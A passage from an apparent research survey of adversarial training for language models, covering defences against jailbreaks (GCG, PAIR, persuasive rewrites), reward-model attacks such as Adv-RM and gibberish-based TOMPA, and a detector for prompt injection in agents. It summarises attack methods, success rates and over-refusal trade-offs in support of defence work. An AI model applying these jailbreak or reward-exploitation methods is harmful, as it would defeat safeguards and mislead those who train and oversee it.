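| Many examples of harmful replies, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

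Ordinary refusal training made PAIR more successful, while the combined training reduced all four rates. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, but the model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests written in the style of the harmful ones. The table can't separate the effect of LAT from that of the embedding shifts. Sheshadri and colleagues warned that their automatic judge counted some harmless replies as successful attacks, and that in some cases these errors made up more than half of the reported successes. They could still jailbreak the model by hand, though they found it relatively difficult.

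### Adding noise to rewritten prompts

By 2025, researchers had tested these defences against a wider range of attacks and found them less effective. In *MixAT*, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) argued that small perturbations of a plain request do not cover most rewrites of it.

Their method, MixAT, first has a language model rewrite a harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, an existing attack called PAP. It then shifts the embeddings of the rewritten prompt, as CAT does for the plain one. If R(x) is the set of rewrites of a request x, the attack searches for the worst case in

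$$\{\,x' + \delta : x' \in R(x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon\,\}$$

MixAT uses rewritten prompts in half of its training batches and plain prompts in the other half, and applies small perturbations to both. A refusal is still the correct reply to a rewritten prompt as long as the rewrite keeps the harmful aim. The rewriting model is not trained, so MixAT avoids the extra computation and mode collapse of a trained attacker.

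Dékány and colleagues tested each defence on 40 HarmBench requests with seven attacks, one of which was simply the unmodified request, and counted how many requests had at least one successful attack. This is a better measure than the average success rate across attacks, because an attacker needs only one attack to work. They also used XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that a model might mistake for harmful ones. The table shows the results for Zephyr-7B.

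| Training | PAP succeeds | PAIR succeeds | GCG succeeds | At least one of seven succeeds | XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 65.0% | 7.5% | 0.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 40.0% | 42.5% | 5.0% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| Rewrites without shifts | 2.5% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Rewrites and shifts on separate prompts | 2.5% | 15.0% | 10.0% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
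| MixAT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with some GCG strings | 0.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

Training on embedding shifts alone protected well against GCG's token strings but poorly against persuasive rewrites, and training on rewrites alone did the reverse. Most of the improvement came from training on both. MixAT applies the shifts to the rewrites, which lowered the last attack figure further, from 22.5% to 15.0%, or three fewer requests out of 40. With other proportions of rewrites, MixAT usually also did better than training on shifts and rewrites separately.

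Adversarial training worked better when the attacks were updated as the model changed. When Dékány and colleagues instead computed all the training attacks in advance on the original model, the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded rose from 12.5% to 25% for Zephyr-7B and from 25% to 52.5% for Llama 3 8B.

MixAT also worked on larger models:

| Model | At least one attack succeeds: original | CAT | MixAT | XSTest requests answered: original | CAT | MixAT |
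|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 100% | 70.0% | 15.0% | 98.8% | 50.8% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 90.0% | 82.5% | 25.0% | 98.0% | 48.4% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 92.5% | 15.0% | 99.2% | 52.4% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 82.5% | 7.5% | 98.8% | 42.0% | 47.2% |

MixAT makes models much more robust, but three of the four models trained with it refused more than half of the harmless requests in XSTest. The 32-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU, a knowledge test, fell only from 81.1% to 80.7%, while its score on MT-Bench, which tests conversation, fell from 85.4 to 70.3 out of 100. A released LAT version of Llama 3 8B was less robust than MixAT, with at least one attack succeeding on 40% of requests, but it answered 63.6% of the XSTest requests and scored 67.3 on MT-Bench, compared with 55.6 for MixAT.

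Some of these figures vary widely between papers and between runs. Xhonneux and colleagues had found that PAIR succeeded on 40% of requests against R2D2 and 10% against CAT, while Dékány and colleagues found 7.5% against R2D2 and 42.5% against CAT. When Dékány and colleagues repeated PAIR against the same CAT model, it succeeded on 42.5%, 17.5% and 5.0% of requests, so a single run is weak evidence of which defence is better. Attack results against MixAT varied much less, but three MixAT models that differed only in their random seed answered 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8% of the XSTest requests.

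A larger test used 240 requests and left out GCG because it takes so much compute. At least one attack succeeded on 56.2% of requests against CAT and 6.7% against MixAT, a difference too large to be noise. PAIR and GCG both tailor their prompts to the model under attack, but none of the seven was an adaptive attack designed to exploit a weakness in MixAT.

### What the training costs

Dékány and colleagues also estimated the price of training Zephyr-7B with each method. The A100 and H200 are GPUs, and the H200 is newer and faster.

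| Training | What the attack changes | Hardware and time | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | Tokens after the request | Eight A100s, 16 hours | $192 |
| CAT | Input embeddings | Two A100s, 6 hours 40 minutes | $20 |
| LAT | Internal activations | One H200, 1 hour 40 minutes | $8 |
| MixAT | The wording, then the input embeddings | Two A100s, 4 hours | $11 |
| MixAT with some GCG strings | As MixAT, plus tokens after some requests | One H200, 16 hours | $80 |

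Papers that count passes through the model report much larger reductions in computation. Xhonneux and colleagues state that their training needs 299 times less computation than R2D2. The totals in their table give that ratio for CAPO and a ratio of about 700 for CAT. However, they assume 2,000 training steps for R2D2, whereas Mazeika and colleagues report 500. Sheshadri and colleagues count the passes relative to ordinary refusal training, and find that R2D2 needs 6,558 times as many and LAT nine times as many. But they measured only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours for LAT than for R2D2. A GPU can run many of GCG's passes at once, so counting passes exaggerates the difference. CAT costs about a tenth as much money as R2D2.

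MixAT takes less compute to train than CAT because it runs for 300 steps instead of 760. The shorter schedule does not explain its robustness, since at least one attack still succeeded on 75% of requests when CAT was trained on a similarly short schedule. Adding GCG strings to only a tenth of the training examples made MixAT take nearly eight times as much compute.

A tenfold saving is still a strong argument for perturbation. A developer can compute fresh attacks for every batch without training an attacker model. The training also needs no judge, because the requests are harmful from the start and a small shift is unlikely to change that. But the developer has to supply those requests, and the shifts only cover inputs close to them. MixAT's results suggest that adding a modest number of varied rewrites, costing less than a dollar per training run, makes up for much of this weakness.

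### Why embedding shifts help against text

An embedding shift usually corresponds to no text, so it is not obvious why training on shifts should protect a model against real prompts. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) studied a much simpler problem that they could solve mathematically. It uses in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. The prompt contains N input-output pairs that follow a hidden linear rule, and the model must predict the output for one more input. During training, an attacker shifts the embeddings of the example inputs by up to ε. At test time, the attacker instead changes the last M inputs themselves, each by up to ρ, to represent a string added to the end of a prompt.

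They proved that the trained model's error under attack is at most

$$O\!\left(\frac{(1 + M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \epsilon^4}\right) + O(1)$$

The O notation leaves out constant factors. The σ terms are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. If σ_min is 1 and the matrix stays the same, raising ε from 1 to 2 increases the denominator from 2 to 17 and makes the first term 8.5 times smaller. Larger shifts during training therefore lower the upper bound on the error from attacks on the input.

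The result depends on several simplifications. The model is a transformer with a single attention layer and no non-linear parts, the data are normally distributed, and the weights start from a convenient pattern. Fu and Wang also replaced the real training loss with a simpler upper bound. Reducing an upper bound doesn't guarantee a lower error, and the embedding matrix may change with ε. The test attack also makes only limited changes to numbers, so the proof explains resistance to appended strings better than resistance to persuasive rewrites. This is consistent with the weakness that Dékány and colleagues found in CAT.

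The formula suggests avoiding singular values that are very large or very small. Fu and Wang's method, ER-CAT, therefore adds a penalty for differences between these values. For example, values of 1, 2 and 3 have a penalty of 2, while three equal values have none. The penalty lengthened training by 9% to 36%.

ER-CAT had mixed results across six chat models. On Llama 2 7B, it lowered GCG's success rate from 23.6% with CAT to 15.6%, and PAIR's from 13.4% to 4.6%, with little loss of quality. On Vicuna-7B, it raised both rates, PAIR's from 7.8% to 16.0%, but the model's answers were much better. A judge preferred them to an older reference model's 65.1% of the time, compared with 36.7% after CAT and 76.9% before any adversarial training. On Llama 3.1 8B, this preference rate fell from 45.7% with CAT to 29.7% with ER-CAT, while the changes in robustness were only small and uneven.

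It is also unclear how much of this the penalty caused. Fu and Wang gave the adversarial part of the loss a weight of 0.5 in CAT and 0.1 in ER-CAT, which could by itself favour answer quality over robustness, as happened with Vicuna-7B. They found no clear trend when they varied the weight of the penalty on two models. They suggested that the optimiser, the program that adjusts the model's parameters, had cancelled out much of the change. Comparing CAT and ER-CAT with equal weights on the adversarial loss would be more informative.

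### Giving hard examples more weight

CAT averages the loss over all the attacked prompts in a batch, so a few serious failures can disappear among many easy successes. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, kept the same attacks but changed the averaging. Their method, WARDEN, looks for the least favourable weighting of the examples that stays close to equal weights. It measures closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a quantity from information theory that describes how far one probability distribution is from another. Apart from a term that doesn't involve the examples, the loss becomes

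$$\tau \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{L/\tau}\big]$$

where L is the loss on one example and τ controls how strongly hard examples dominate. For two examples with losses of 1 and 3, a τ of 10 gives them weights of 45% and 55%, while a τ of 1 gives 12% and 88%. WARDEN can recalculate τ for each batch, which worked better in the experiments than keeping it fixed.

With CAPO on Mistral-7B, this version cut the average success rate of four attacks from 44.1% to 20.6%. The share of simple harmless requests that the model answered fell only from 97.5% to 95%. On Zephyr-7B, the average success rate of the attacks fell from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. Gains on top of MixAT were at most about two percentage points, because there was little left to improve.

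The four attacks were plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. Zhang and colleagues did not include PAP or PAIR, the rewriting attacks that had most often broken CAT. They acknowledge that giving more weight to hard training examples doesn't guarantee protection against attacks of a different kind. The method can't give more weight to persuasive rewrites that never appear in training.

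### Larger models

Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured how model size affects adversarial training over a much wider range, from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. They mainly studied classification tasks such as spam detection, because even the smallest models can do these well. They trained the models on GCG strings, with 1,000 attacked examples per round.

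Size alone did not reliably protect a model. Before adversarial training, GCG fooled the smallest film-review classifier almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time, but on spam some larger models were easier to fool than smaller ones. Mazeika and colleagues had also found no link between size and robustness within families of chat models. With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computation in total because each example took more computation to process.

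Howe and colleagues then examined how much extra computation an attacker needs when the defender trains for longer. In all the models they tested, when the defender doubled their computation, the attacker needed less than twice as much, which gave the attacker an advantage. If, for example, each doubling by the defender required only 1.4 times as much from the attacker, then after ten doublings the defender would use 1,024 times as much computation as at the start, and the attacker about 30 times as much.

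The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that sufficiently large models might eventually become harder to attack than to defend. They are extrapolating beyond the model sizes they tested, from experiments on classifiers attacked with appended strings. Cheaper training attacks, such as embedding shifts, would let a defender do more rounds for the same money, but the study did not train on them, so it doesn't show whether those rounds would protect as well against attacks in real text.

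## 2025–2026: comparisons on reward models, rankers and detectors

A fair test of the two approaches would train one copy of a model on small changes and another on generated texts, using the same amount of compute, and then attack both copies in both ways. The studies that come closest to this use models that output a score instead of a reply. Somebody has to decide whether a chat model's reply is harmful, whereas an attack on a reward model, which scores a chat model's answers, succeeds if a bad answer outscores a good one. Search engines also use scoring models. A retriever picks out passages that might answer a query, and a reranker sorts them by relevance. An attack on these models succeeds if an irrelevant passage ranks first.

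A reward model also faces attacks from the chat model it is used to train. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a chat model to write answers that a reward model scores highly. The chat model can write anything, and answers that exploit flaws in the scoring earn high rewards. A reward model that resists attack should therefore also work better for training.

### Answers that one reward model likes and another doesn't

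Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model with reinforcement learning to write bad answers that a target reward model scores well. Their method, Adv-RM, uses a second reward model in place of a human judge. Let R₁ be the target's score for an answer, R₂ the second model's score, and T the target's average score for an ordinary model's answers to the same prompt. The attacker's reward is

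$$R_{\text{adv}} = \begin{cases} R_1 - \lambda R_2 & \text{if } R_1 > T \\ R_1 - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The constant C is large enough that an answer below the threshold always earns less than one above it. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ. Suppose λ is 10, C is 25 and T is 0. An answer that the target scores at 0.5 and the second model at −2 earns 20.5. One that both models score highly, at 2 and 1.5, earns −13, and one that the target scores at −0.5 earns −25.5. Above the threshold, lowering the second model's score by a point increases the reward ten times as much as raising the target's score by a point. The attacker therefore learns to write answers that are as bad as possible but that the target still scores slightly above average.

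Ziegler and colleagues had also rewarded an attacker for disagreement between two models, and often found that the classifier that had flagged the text was wrong. Adv-RM rewards only one direction of disagreement and searches for extreme cases. Bukharin and colleagues tested whether disagreement indicates low quality in a synthetic setting, where a larger reward model supplied the "true" scores. Disagreement had almost no correlation with quality for ordinary answers (−0.05), but a strong negative one for the attacker's answers (−0.70).

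A filter then discards the weaker attacks, keeping an answer only if the target scores it above T and R₁ − λR₂ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average for ordinary answers.

### Comparing Adv-RM with word swaps

In the synthetic setting, the target and the second model were both 8-billion-parameter reward models that differed only in the order of their training data. For each of 128 test prompts, Adv-RM found an answer that the target scored higher than another answer but that had a lower true score. TextFooler did so for 18.8% of prompts, and StyleAdv, which rewrites an answer in styles such as Shakespearean English, for none. A stricter definition of success required the target to score the answer above average and the answer's true score to be more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. Adv-RM also met this definition on every prompt, while the other two methods met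 it on none.

This comparison is less informative than it looks. TextFooler and StyleAdv start from an ordinary answer and try to keep its meaning, so they rarely produce the very bad answers that the strict definition requires. They also had no training and made 50 attempts per prompt (100 for TextFooler, according to the paper's appendix). Adv-RM needed only four attempts at test time, but it had first trained on the target's scores for about 192 GPU-hours. It was also the only method that used a second reward model.

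Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three large reward models that ranked near the top of a public benchmark. They compared Adv-RM with TextFooler and with ordinary reinforcement learning, which trained a chat model to maximise the target reward model's score. They ran this training for three times the length that gave the best results. Four people judged 50 attacks per method, and two language models judged attacks on 128 prompts.

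| Target reward model | TextFooler, judged by people | Ordinary RL, judged by people | Adv-RM, judged by people | Adv-RM, judged by DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, judged by Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 19.6% | 20.0% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 13.2% | 23.6% | 83.0% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 17.9% | 17.7% | 78.9% | 76% | 82% |

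A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on the target's scores could write any text, but it did little better than TextFooler. Most of its high-scoring answers were decent, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. Adv-RM's success therefore comes from its reward, not from reinforcement learning or the freedom to write whole texts. In the synthetic setting, giving the two reward models equal weight in the formula cut success from 92.9% to 16.4%, removing the threshold cut it to zero, and removing the filter cut it to 73.3%.

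Each target had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter model gave them to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the largest model gave them to answers without punctuation. Attacks on one Nemotron model did not work on the other.

The measured success rate depends heavily on the judge. People counted 83% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model as successes, while Llama 405B counted 24%. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the attacks may also fool language-model judges.

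### Training on the attacks

To harden a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues paired each attack with an ordinary answer that the target model had scored above average, and labelled the ordinary answer as better. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch, attacked the new model, and repeated the process. After two rounds, they no longer found successful attacks with Adv-RM.

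In RLHF with the hardened reward models, chat models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model before their quality began to fall. In the synthetic setting, the best quality they reached was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was stability. Accuracy on RewardBench, a test of how well reward models rank answers, barely changed, at 84.0% compared with 83.3%.

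Some of this benefit is possible without an attacker. RRM, which adds training pairs whose worse answer is taken at random from a different prompt, was a strong baseline, though training with Adv-RM was more stable. Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar. The full Adv-RM procedure took 672 GPU-hours, three times as many as ordinary RLHF, and no experiment tested whether using the extra computation another way would have helped as much.

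They also did not train a reward model on attacks by TextFooler or StyleAdv. Their results compare small changes with generated texts as ways to attack a reward model, but do not show which makes better training data.

### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

Adv-RM's attacker starts as an ordinary chat model, so it begins with fluent answers and mostly explores texts close to them. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction by scrambling the attacker's output before the reward model scores it. For example, if the scrambling turns "the" into "Concat", "dog" into "LoginPage" and "ran" into "jetzt", then when the attacker writes "the dog ran", the reward model receives "Concat LoginPage jetzt". They then used the score to train the attacker on the words it originally wrote. The scrambling stays the same during training, so the attacker can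 learn which of its own words lead to high scores.

The researchers scrambled the text either by shuffling the vocabulary at random or by decoding one model's output token numbers with the vocabulary of another model, which numbers its tokens differently. The attack, called TOMPA, needs only the target's scores. It also needs no judge, because its answers are plainly worse than real ones.

The main target was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model that had ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. The attacker trained on 10,000 prompts and generated eight answers to each of 100 other prompts. An attack succeeded if its answer outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

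| Answers | Average score | Outscored GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.5 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% |
| TOMPA, another model's vocabulary | 33.6 | 97.6% |
| TOMPA, shuffled vocabulary | 43.8 | 100% |

One winning answer to a request for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog consisted of programming terms, punctuation and fragments of several languages. It scored 43.75, compared with 30.63 for GPT-5's story. The two versions of the attack also succeeded on 97.9% and 92.9% of answers against a reward model based on Qwen, a different language model.

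Random tokens scored badly, so the reward model doesn't give high scores to everything unfamiliar. Shuffled answers also scored badly before training, averaging −18.2 and beating GPT-5 about 1% of the time. Reinforcement learning therefore found specific patterns that the reward model overrates, and these patterns lay well outside readable language. An attacker that has to write fluently would miss these failures however long it trained.

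Zhang and colleagues did not run Adv-RM on the same targets as TOMPA, so the two methods can't be compared directly. Their findings overlap a little, since Adv-RM also found gibberish inside long answers. TOMPA's results may apply less to ordinary RLHF, which usually includes a drift penalty that Zhang and colleagues switched off. With the penalty on, gibberish would have to score high enough to outweigh it.

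The attack's success also depended on answer length. In the version that used another model's vocabulary, the answers' first 1,792 tokens scored about 7 on average, well below GPT-5's answers, and only the full 2,048 tokens scored above 30. A shorter limit on answers would have stopped these attacks, but an attacker could train under that limit too. The researchers suggest using TOMPA's output for adversarial training but did not try it.

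### Small edits with a long search

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) found that small edits can fool reward models, despite TextFooler's poor results against them. They gave the attacks a much larger budget and a more suitable goal. Each attack started from an answer that people had rejected and edited it until it outscored the preferred one. At each step, the search tried 256 versions and kept the best 16, for up to 512 steps, or about 131,000 versions of a single text.

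The study covers a retriever, a reranker and a reward model with 3 billion parameters. It includes three kinds of edits:

- Simple edits insert, delete or swap characters, or duplicate, delete or swap words.
- Gradient-guided swaps replace tokens in the manner of HotFlip, which requires access to the model's internals.
- Language-model swaps replace words with alternatives that a language model finds plausible in context.

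Other attacks insert content. One adds an unrelated sentence to a good text and succeeds if the score rises at all. Another, used only on search models, adds the user's query to an irrelevant passage and succeeds if the passage then ranks first.

For training on edits and inserted sentences, Tamber and colleagues penalised the model only when the attacked text x′ scored higher than the original x:

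$$w \max\big(0,\; s(x') - s(x)\big)^2$$

Here s is the score and w the weight of the penalty. If an edit raises a score from 2.0 to 2.5, the penalty before weighting is 0.25. If the score drops to 1.8, there is no penalty. This avoids part of the labelling problem that affects other training on edited text. Random damage may well make an answer worse, so the model can score the edited text lower than the original and is penalised only for scoring it higher.

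The researchers also trained models on embedding shifts and on paraphrases by a language model, which had to score about the same as the originals. A combined version used everything except the paraphrases. The first table shows the average number of edits that attacks on the reward model needed, with failed attacks counted as 512 edits, so a higher number means a more robust model. The last column gives the share of inserted sentences that raised the score.

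| Reward model trained on | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Language-model swaps | Inserted sentences that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 98 | 94 | 49 | 2.33% |
| Simple edits | 256 | 176 | 71 | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 226 | 258 | 76 | 2.04% |
| Embedding shifts | 148 | 123 | 66 | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 163 | 142 | 74 | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 128 | 118 | 61 | 2.23% |
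| Combined | 276 | 272 | 83 | 0.03% |

Training on one kind of edit also helped against the others. Training on embedding shifts gave some protection against every kind of edit, but much less than training on real edits did. Ebrahimi and colleagues had found the same for a news classifier. Training on inserted sentences almost eliminated that attack, and for the reward model it also protected against edits better than training on embedding shifts did.

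The reranker showed a different pattern:

| Reranker trained on | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Language-model swaps | Inserted sentences that worked | Inserted queries that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 122 | 62 | 88 | 21.1% | 3.08% |
| Simple edits | 270 | 106 | 115 | 23.0% | 3.05% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 202 | 178 | 111 | 21.8% | 2.96% |
| Embedding shifts | 168 | 76 | 91 | 20.1% | 3.29% |
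| Inserted content | 112 | 52 | 83 | 0.20% | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 114 | 55 | 88 | 21.1% | 2.57% |
| Combined | 273 | 151 | 116 | 0.32% | 0.03% |

Here training on edits gave almost no protection against inserted content, and training on inserted content made the reranker slightly easier to fool with edits. Only combined training protected against both. For the retriever, it cut the success rate of sentence insertion from 31.2% to 10.4% and raised the number of simple edits needed from 63 to 163. Training on one kind of attack can give almost no protection against another, even when both keep most of the existing text.

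These models remain far from secure. With combined training, simple edits still succeeded against the reward model 62.7% of the time and language-model swaps 97.0% of the time. Tamber and colleagues caution that these figures don't mean the training failed, because they chose an attack budget large enough to break most models and then measured how much work that took. With a smaller budget, the trained retriever looked far more robust than it was.

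Some successful attacks may also have improved the answer. The study assumes that a rejected answer stays worse than the preferred one however much an attack edits it, but dozens of plausible word swaps could occasionally turn a wrong answer into a right one.

Models of the same type started from the same base and trained on the same data, which makes the rows easier to compare than results from separate papers. But the attacks used in training took only one step, and the researchers tuned the strength of each method for low loss on ordinary text. A method might have protected the models better at a strength chosen for robustness. The edit tests also favour training on edits, since the attacker makes the same kinds of changes with a longer search.

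### From small edits to a chat model in training

Tamber and colleagues did not test their models against an attacker like Adv-RM's, but they used reward models with combined training in RLHF, where the chat model can produce any text. A language-model judge compared the resulting chat models on 1,774 prompts. With medium-strength adversarial training, the judge preferred the chat model trained with the hardened reward model on 46.3% of prompts and the one trained with an ordinary reward model on 42.6%. With twice the drift penalty, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. The rest were ties. Chat models trained with the hardened reward models also drifted less from their starting point.

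These gains are small but statistically significant, and are among the few signs that training on small changes can help against a model that writes whole texts. The evidence is indirect because a chat model under a drift penalty explores far less than a dedicated attacker, and the judge measured the quality of its answers rather than the number of flaws it had exploited. The combined training also included inserted sentences, so it isn't clear how much the small edits and embedding shifts contributed.

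A direct comparison with Adv-RM would be more useful. The experiments that found longer stable training with Adv-RM used different data, a different RLHF program and fewer test prompts, so we can't tell from the two sets of results which reward model is better for training. Bukharin and colleagues did not report whether their hardened Adv-RM models resist a long search over small edits.

### Shifts and paraphrases in one detector

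*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared embedding perturbations with rewritten text under much more similar conditions. Its detector guards against prompt injection in the web pages and emails that AI agents read while acting on a user's behalf. It deletes any sentence that looks like a malicious instruction before the agent reads the text.

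Whether a sentence is malicious depends on what the user asked for. "Send the money to this account" could be an attack or something the user wants. The detector therefore gives a small neural network two vectors for each sentence. The first is the embedding of the sentence alone. The second is the embedding of the user's request and the whole document, minus the embedding of the same text without the sentence. From these, the network estimates the probability that the sentence is malicious.

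Liu and colleagues then took one trained detector and continued its training in two ways. In one version, the program shifted the two lists directly, taking one gradient step to make each malicious sentence look harmless. It recomputed these shifts for every batch. In the other version, a language model wrote up to 21 paraphrases of each malicious instruction in advance, three in each of seven styles. Both versions used the same loss:

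$$\alpha L_{\text{attack}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{ordinary}}$$

A higher α puts more weight on the attacks. For the test, a much stronger attacker rewrote each injection over six rounds, learning after each round whether it had succeeded against the protected agent. Tests with fixed attacks can be misleading. PIGuard, an existing detector, let through none of the standard attacks on AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks, but 26.7% of the adaptive ones succeeded.

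The table shows results for an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. AgentDyn is a harder set of tasks, with tools and attack goals the detector had not seen in training. "Tasks" is the share of the user's tasks the agent completed when not under attack, and "attacks" is the share of adaptive attacks that succeeded.

| Training | α | AgentDojo: tasks | AgentDojo: attacks | AgentDyn: tasks | AgentDyn: attacks |
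|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | – | 65.8% | 52.5% | 46.7% | 35.1% |
| Detector without adversarial training | 0 | 57.6% | 8.0% | 36.7% | 8.6% |
| Shifts | 0.005 | 57.7% | 6.6% | 26.3% | 8.1% |
| Paraphrases | 0.005 | 57.1% | 6.6% | 26.7% | 8.3% |
| Shifts | 0.01 | 49.4% | 4.2% | 24.7% | 6.9% |
| Paraphrases | 0.01 | 50.5% | 3.8% | 26.1% | 6.5% |
| Shifts | 0.05 | 44.0% | 2.1% | 7.0% | 2.9% |
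| Paraphrases | 0.05 | 41.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 1.6% |

Training on paraphrases and training on embedding shifts gave nearly the same trade-off between safety and usefulness, with paraphrases often slightly ahead. This is a good result for embedding shifts, which take far less computation. The results were close even though the shifts may not correspond to any possible sentence and the test attacker rewrites text, as the paraphraser does. MixAT's earlier experiments on chat models were much less favourable to embedding shifts, as persuasive rewrites often defeated models trained only on shifts.

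The difference may be due to where the shifts are applied. Methods such as CAT shift the embedding of each token, and a rewrite can change every token. Liu and colleagues shift a summary of the whole sentence. Two sentences with the same meaning may have similar summaries even if they share few words, so a moderate shift could cover many paraphrases. The researchers did not test this explanation.

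The paraphraser was also a weak example of a generated attack because it never learned which paraphrases fooled the detector, whereas the shifts adapted to the detector throughout training. A paraphraser trained with reinforcement learning might have improved the detector more, but it would have required more compute.

The benefit of either method is less clear on AgentDyn. Even with α at 0.001, the agent completed 27–28% of its tasks, compared with 36.7% with the original detector, and attacks succeeded slightly more often. Such a small weight on the attacks seems unlikely to have caused the whole drop. The other versions had three more passes through the data than the original detector, so the extra training may be partly responsible. At higher values of α, attacks became rare largely because the detector deleted so much text that the agent could hardly do its work.

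The effect also varied by task. On banking tasks, adversarial training made successful attacks much rarer with almost no loss of usefulness, but on tasks involving GitHub, a code-sharing site, it blocked only a few more attacks and made the agent much less useful. Liu and colleagues recommend choosing α separately for each use.

### An attacker that learns from examples

The malicious-instruction detector was trained on a fixed set of paraphrases. In *Fight Poison with Poison*, Duan, Zhou and Li (2026) instead updated the attacker at every step, without reinforcement learning. Their method, REACT, trains a detector of machine-written text from 32 to 256 labelled examples. RADAR, which trains a paraphraser and a detector against each other, originally used 160,000 documents.

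REACT's attacker is a language model whose weights stay the same. What changes is its prompt. Each step works as follows:

1. A small stand-in for the detector scores every text in a collection and picks out the most human-looking and the most machine-looking one.
2. The language model rewrites a new text, imitating the human-looking example and avoiding the style of the other.
3. The real detector labels the rewrite, and the stand-in trains to predict that label.
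4. The detector trains on the original text and the rewrite, with the rewrite labelled as machine-written.
5. The rewrite joins the collection, where it can serve as an example later.

The attacker therefore needs only the detector's final label, while RADAR's paraphraser learns from the detector's estimated probabilities. As with RADAR, the correct label is known in advance. During training, the attacker also rewrites human texts, and these rewrites count as machine-written too.

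With so few real examples, a constant supply of rewrites could have dominated the training, so Duan and colleagues gave the rewrites less weight. They also added a second loss that compares the detector's internal representation of each text with that of its rewrite. This loss pulls the two representations together if the original text is machine-written and pushes them apart if it is human-written.

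The researchers trained RADAR and several other detectors using the same examples and underlying model, RoBERTa-base. They measured performance on unaltered text with F1, which combines the share of machine-written texts a detector finds with the share of the texts it flags that are machine-written. Averaged over four datasets and four training-set sizes, REACT scored 93.7, GREATER (another adversarially trained detector) 88.8, RADAR 87.8, and RoBERTa-base without adversarial training 87.1.

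REACT's advantage was largest when data were scarce. On the OUTFOX dataset, it classified 95.6% of texts correctly after 32 examples, compared with 77.3% for RADAR. After 256 examples, the figures were 98.0% and 97.1%. On RAID, the hardest dataset, REACT was slightly less accurate on average than Fast DetectGPT, a detector that needs little or no training.

Four attacks from earlier papers, including paraphrasing and back-translation, succeeded against REACT 10.0% of the time on average. That rate was 3.7 percentage points lower than the average for the best competing detector in each setting. For the most successful of the four attacks, the average gap was 8.2 points. These improvements are modest but fairly consistent. REACT had the lowest average attack success rate in 14 of 16 settings.

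RADAR's weaker results here don't show that reinforcement learning makes a worse attacker, because RADAR was designed for large datasets and REACT also differs from it in its second loss and the weight it gives to rewrites. Duan and colleagues came closer to isolating the attacker when they kept REACT's detector and changed only how they instructed the language model. A fixed instruction to write like a human led to lower accuracy and more successful attacks than the pair of examples the stand-in picked. Giving the model several randomly chosen pairs sometimes helped, but the results were erratic. With four random pairs, attacks on RAID succeeded about 20% of the time after training on 128 examples and nearly 70% after training on 64. Choosing examples according to the detector's current behaviour thus seems to make the attacks more useful for training, even when the language model that writes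 them is not trained.

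## 2025–2026: attacker and defender trained together

MART updated its attacker and defender only four times, each after a large round of attacks. From 2025, several research groups moved to joint reinforcement learning, in which the attacker writes a small batch of prompts, the defender answers them, and both learn from the outcome before the next batch. This cycle repeats hundreds of times. The frequent updates give the attacker less time to settle on one type of attack and reduce the time the defender spends training on attacks that no longer work.

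### Why taking turns can go in circles

A small game shows the problem with long turns. Suppose an attacker knows two attacks, A and B, and the defender can patch only one. Each attack succeeds 80% of the time if unpatched and 10% if patched.

| Attack success | Defender patches A | Defender patches B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker uses A | 10% | 80% |
| Attacker uses B | 80% | 10% |

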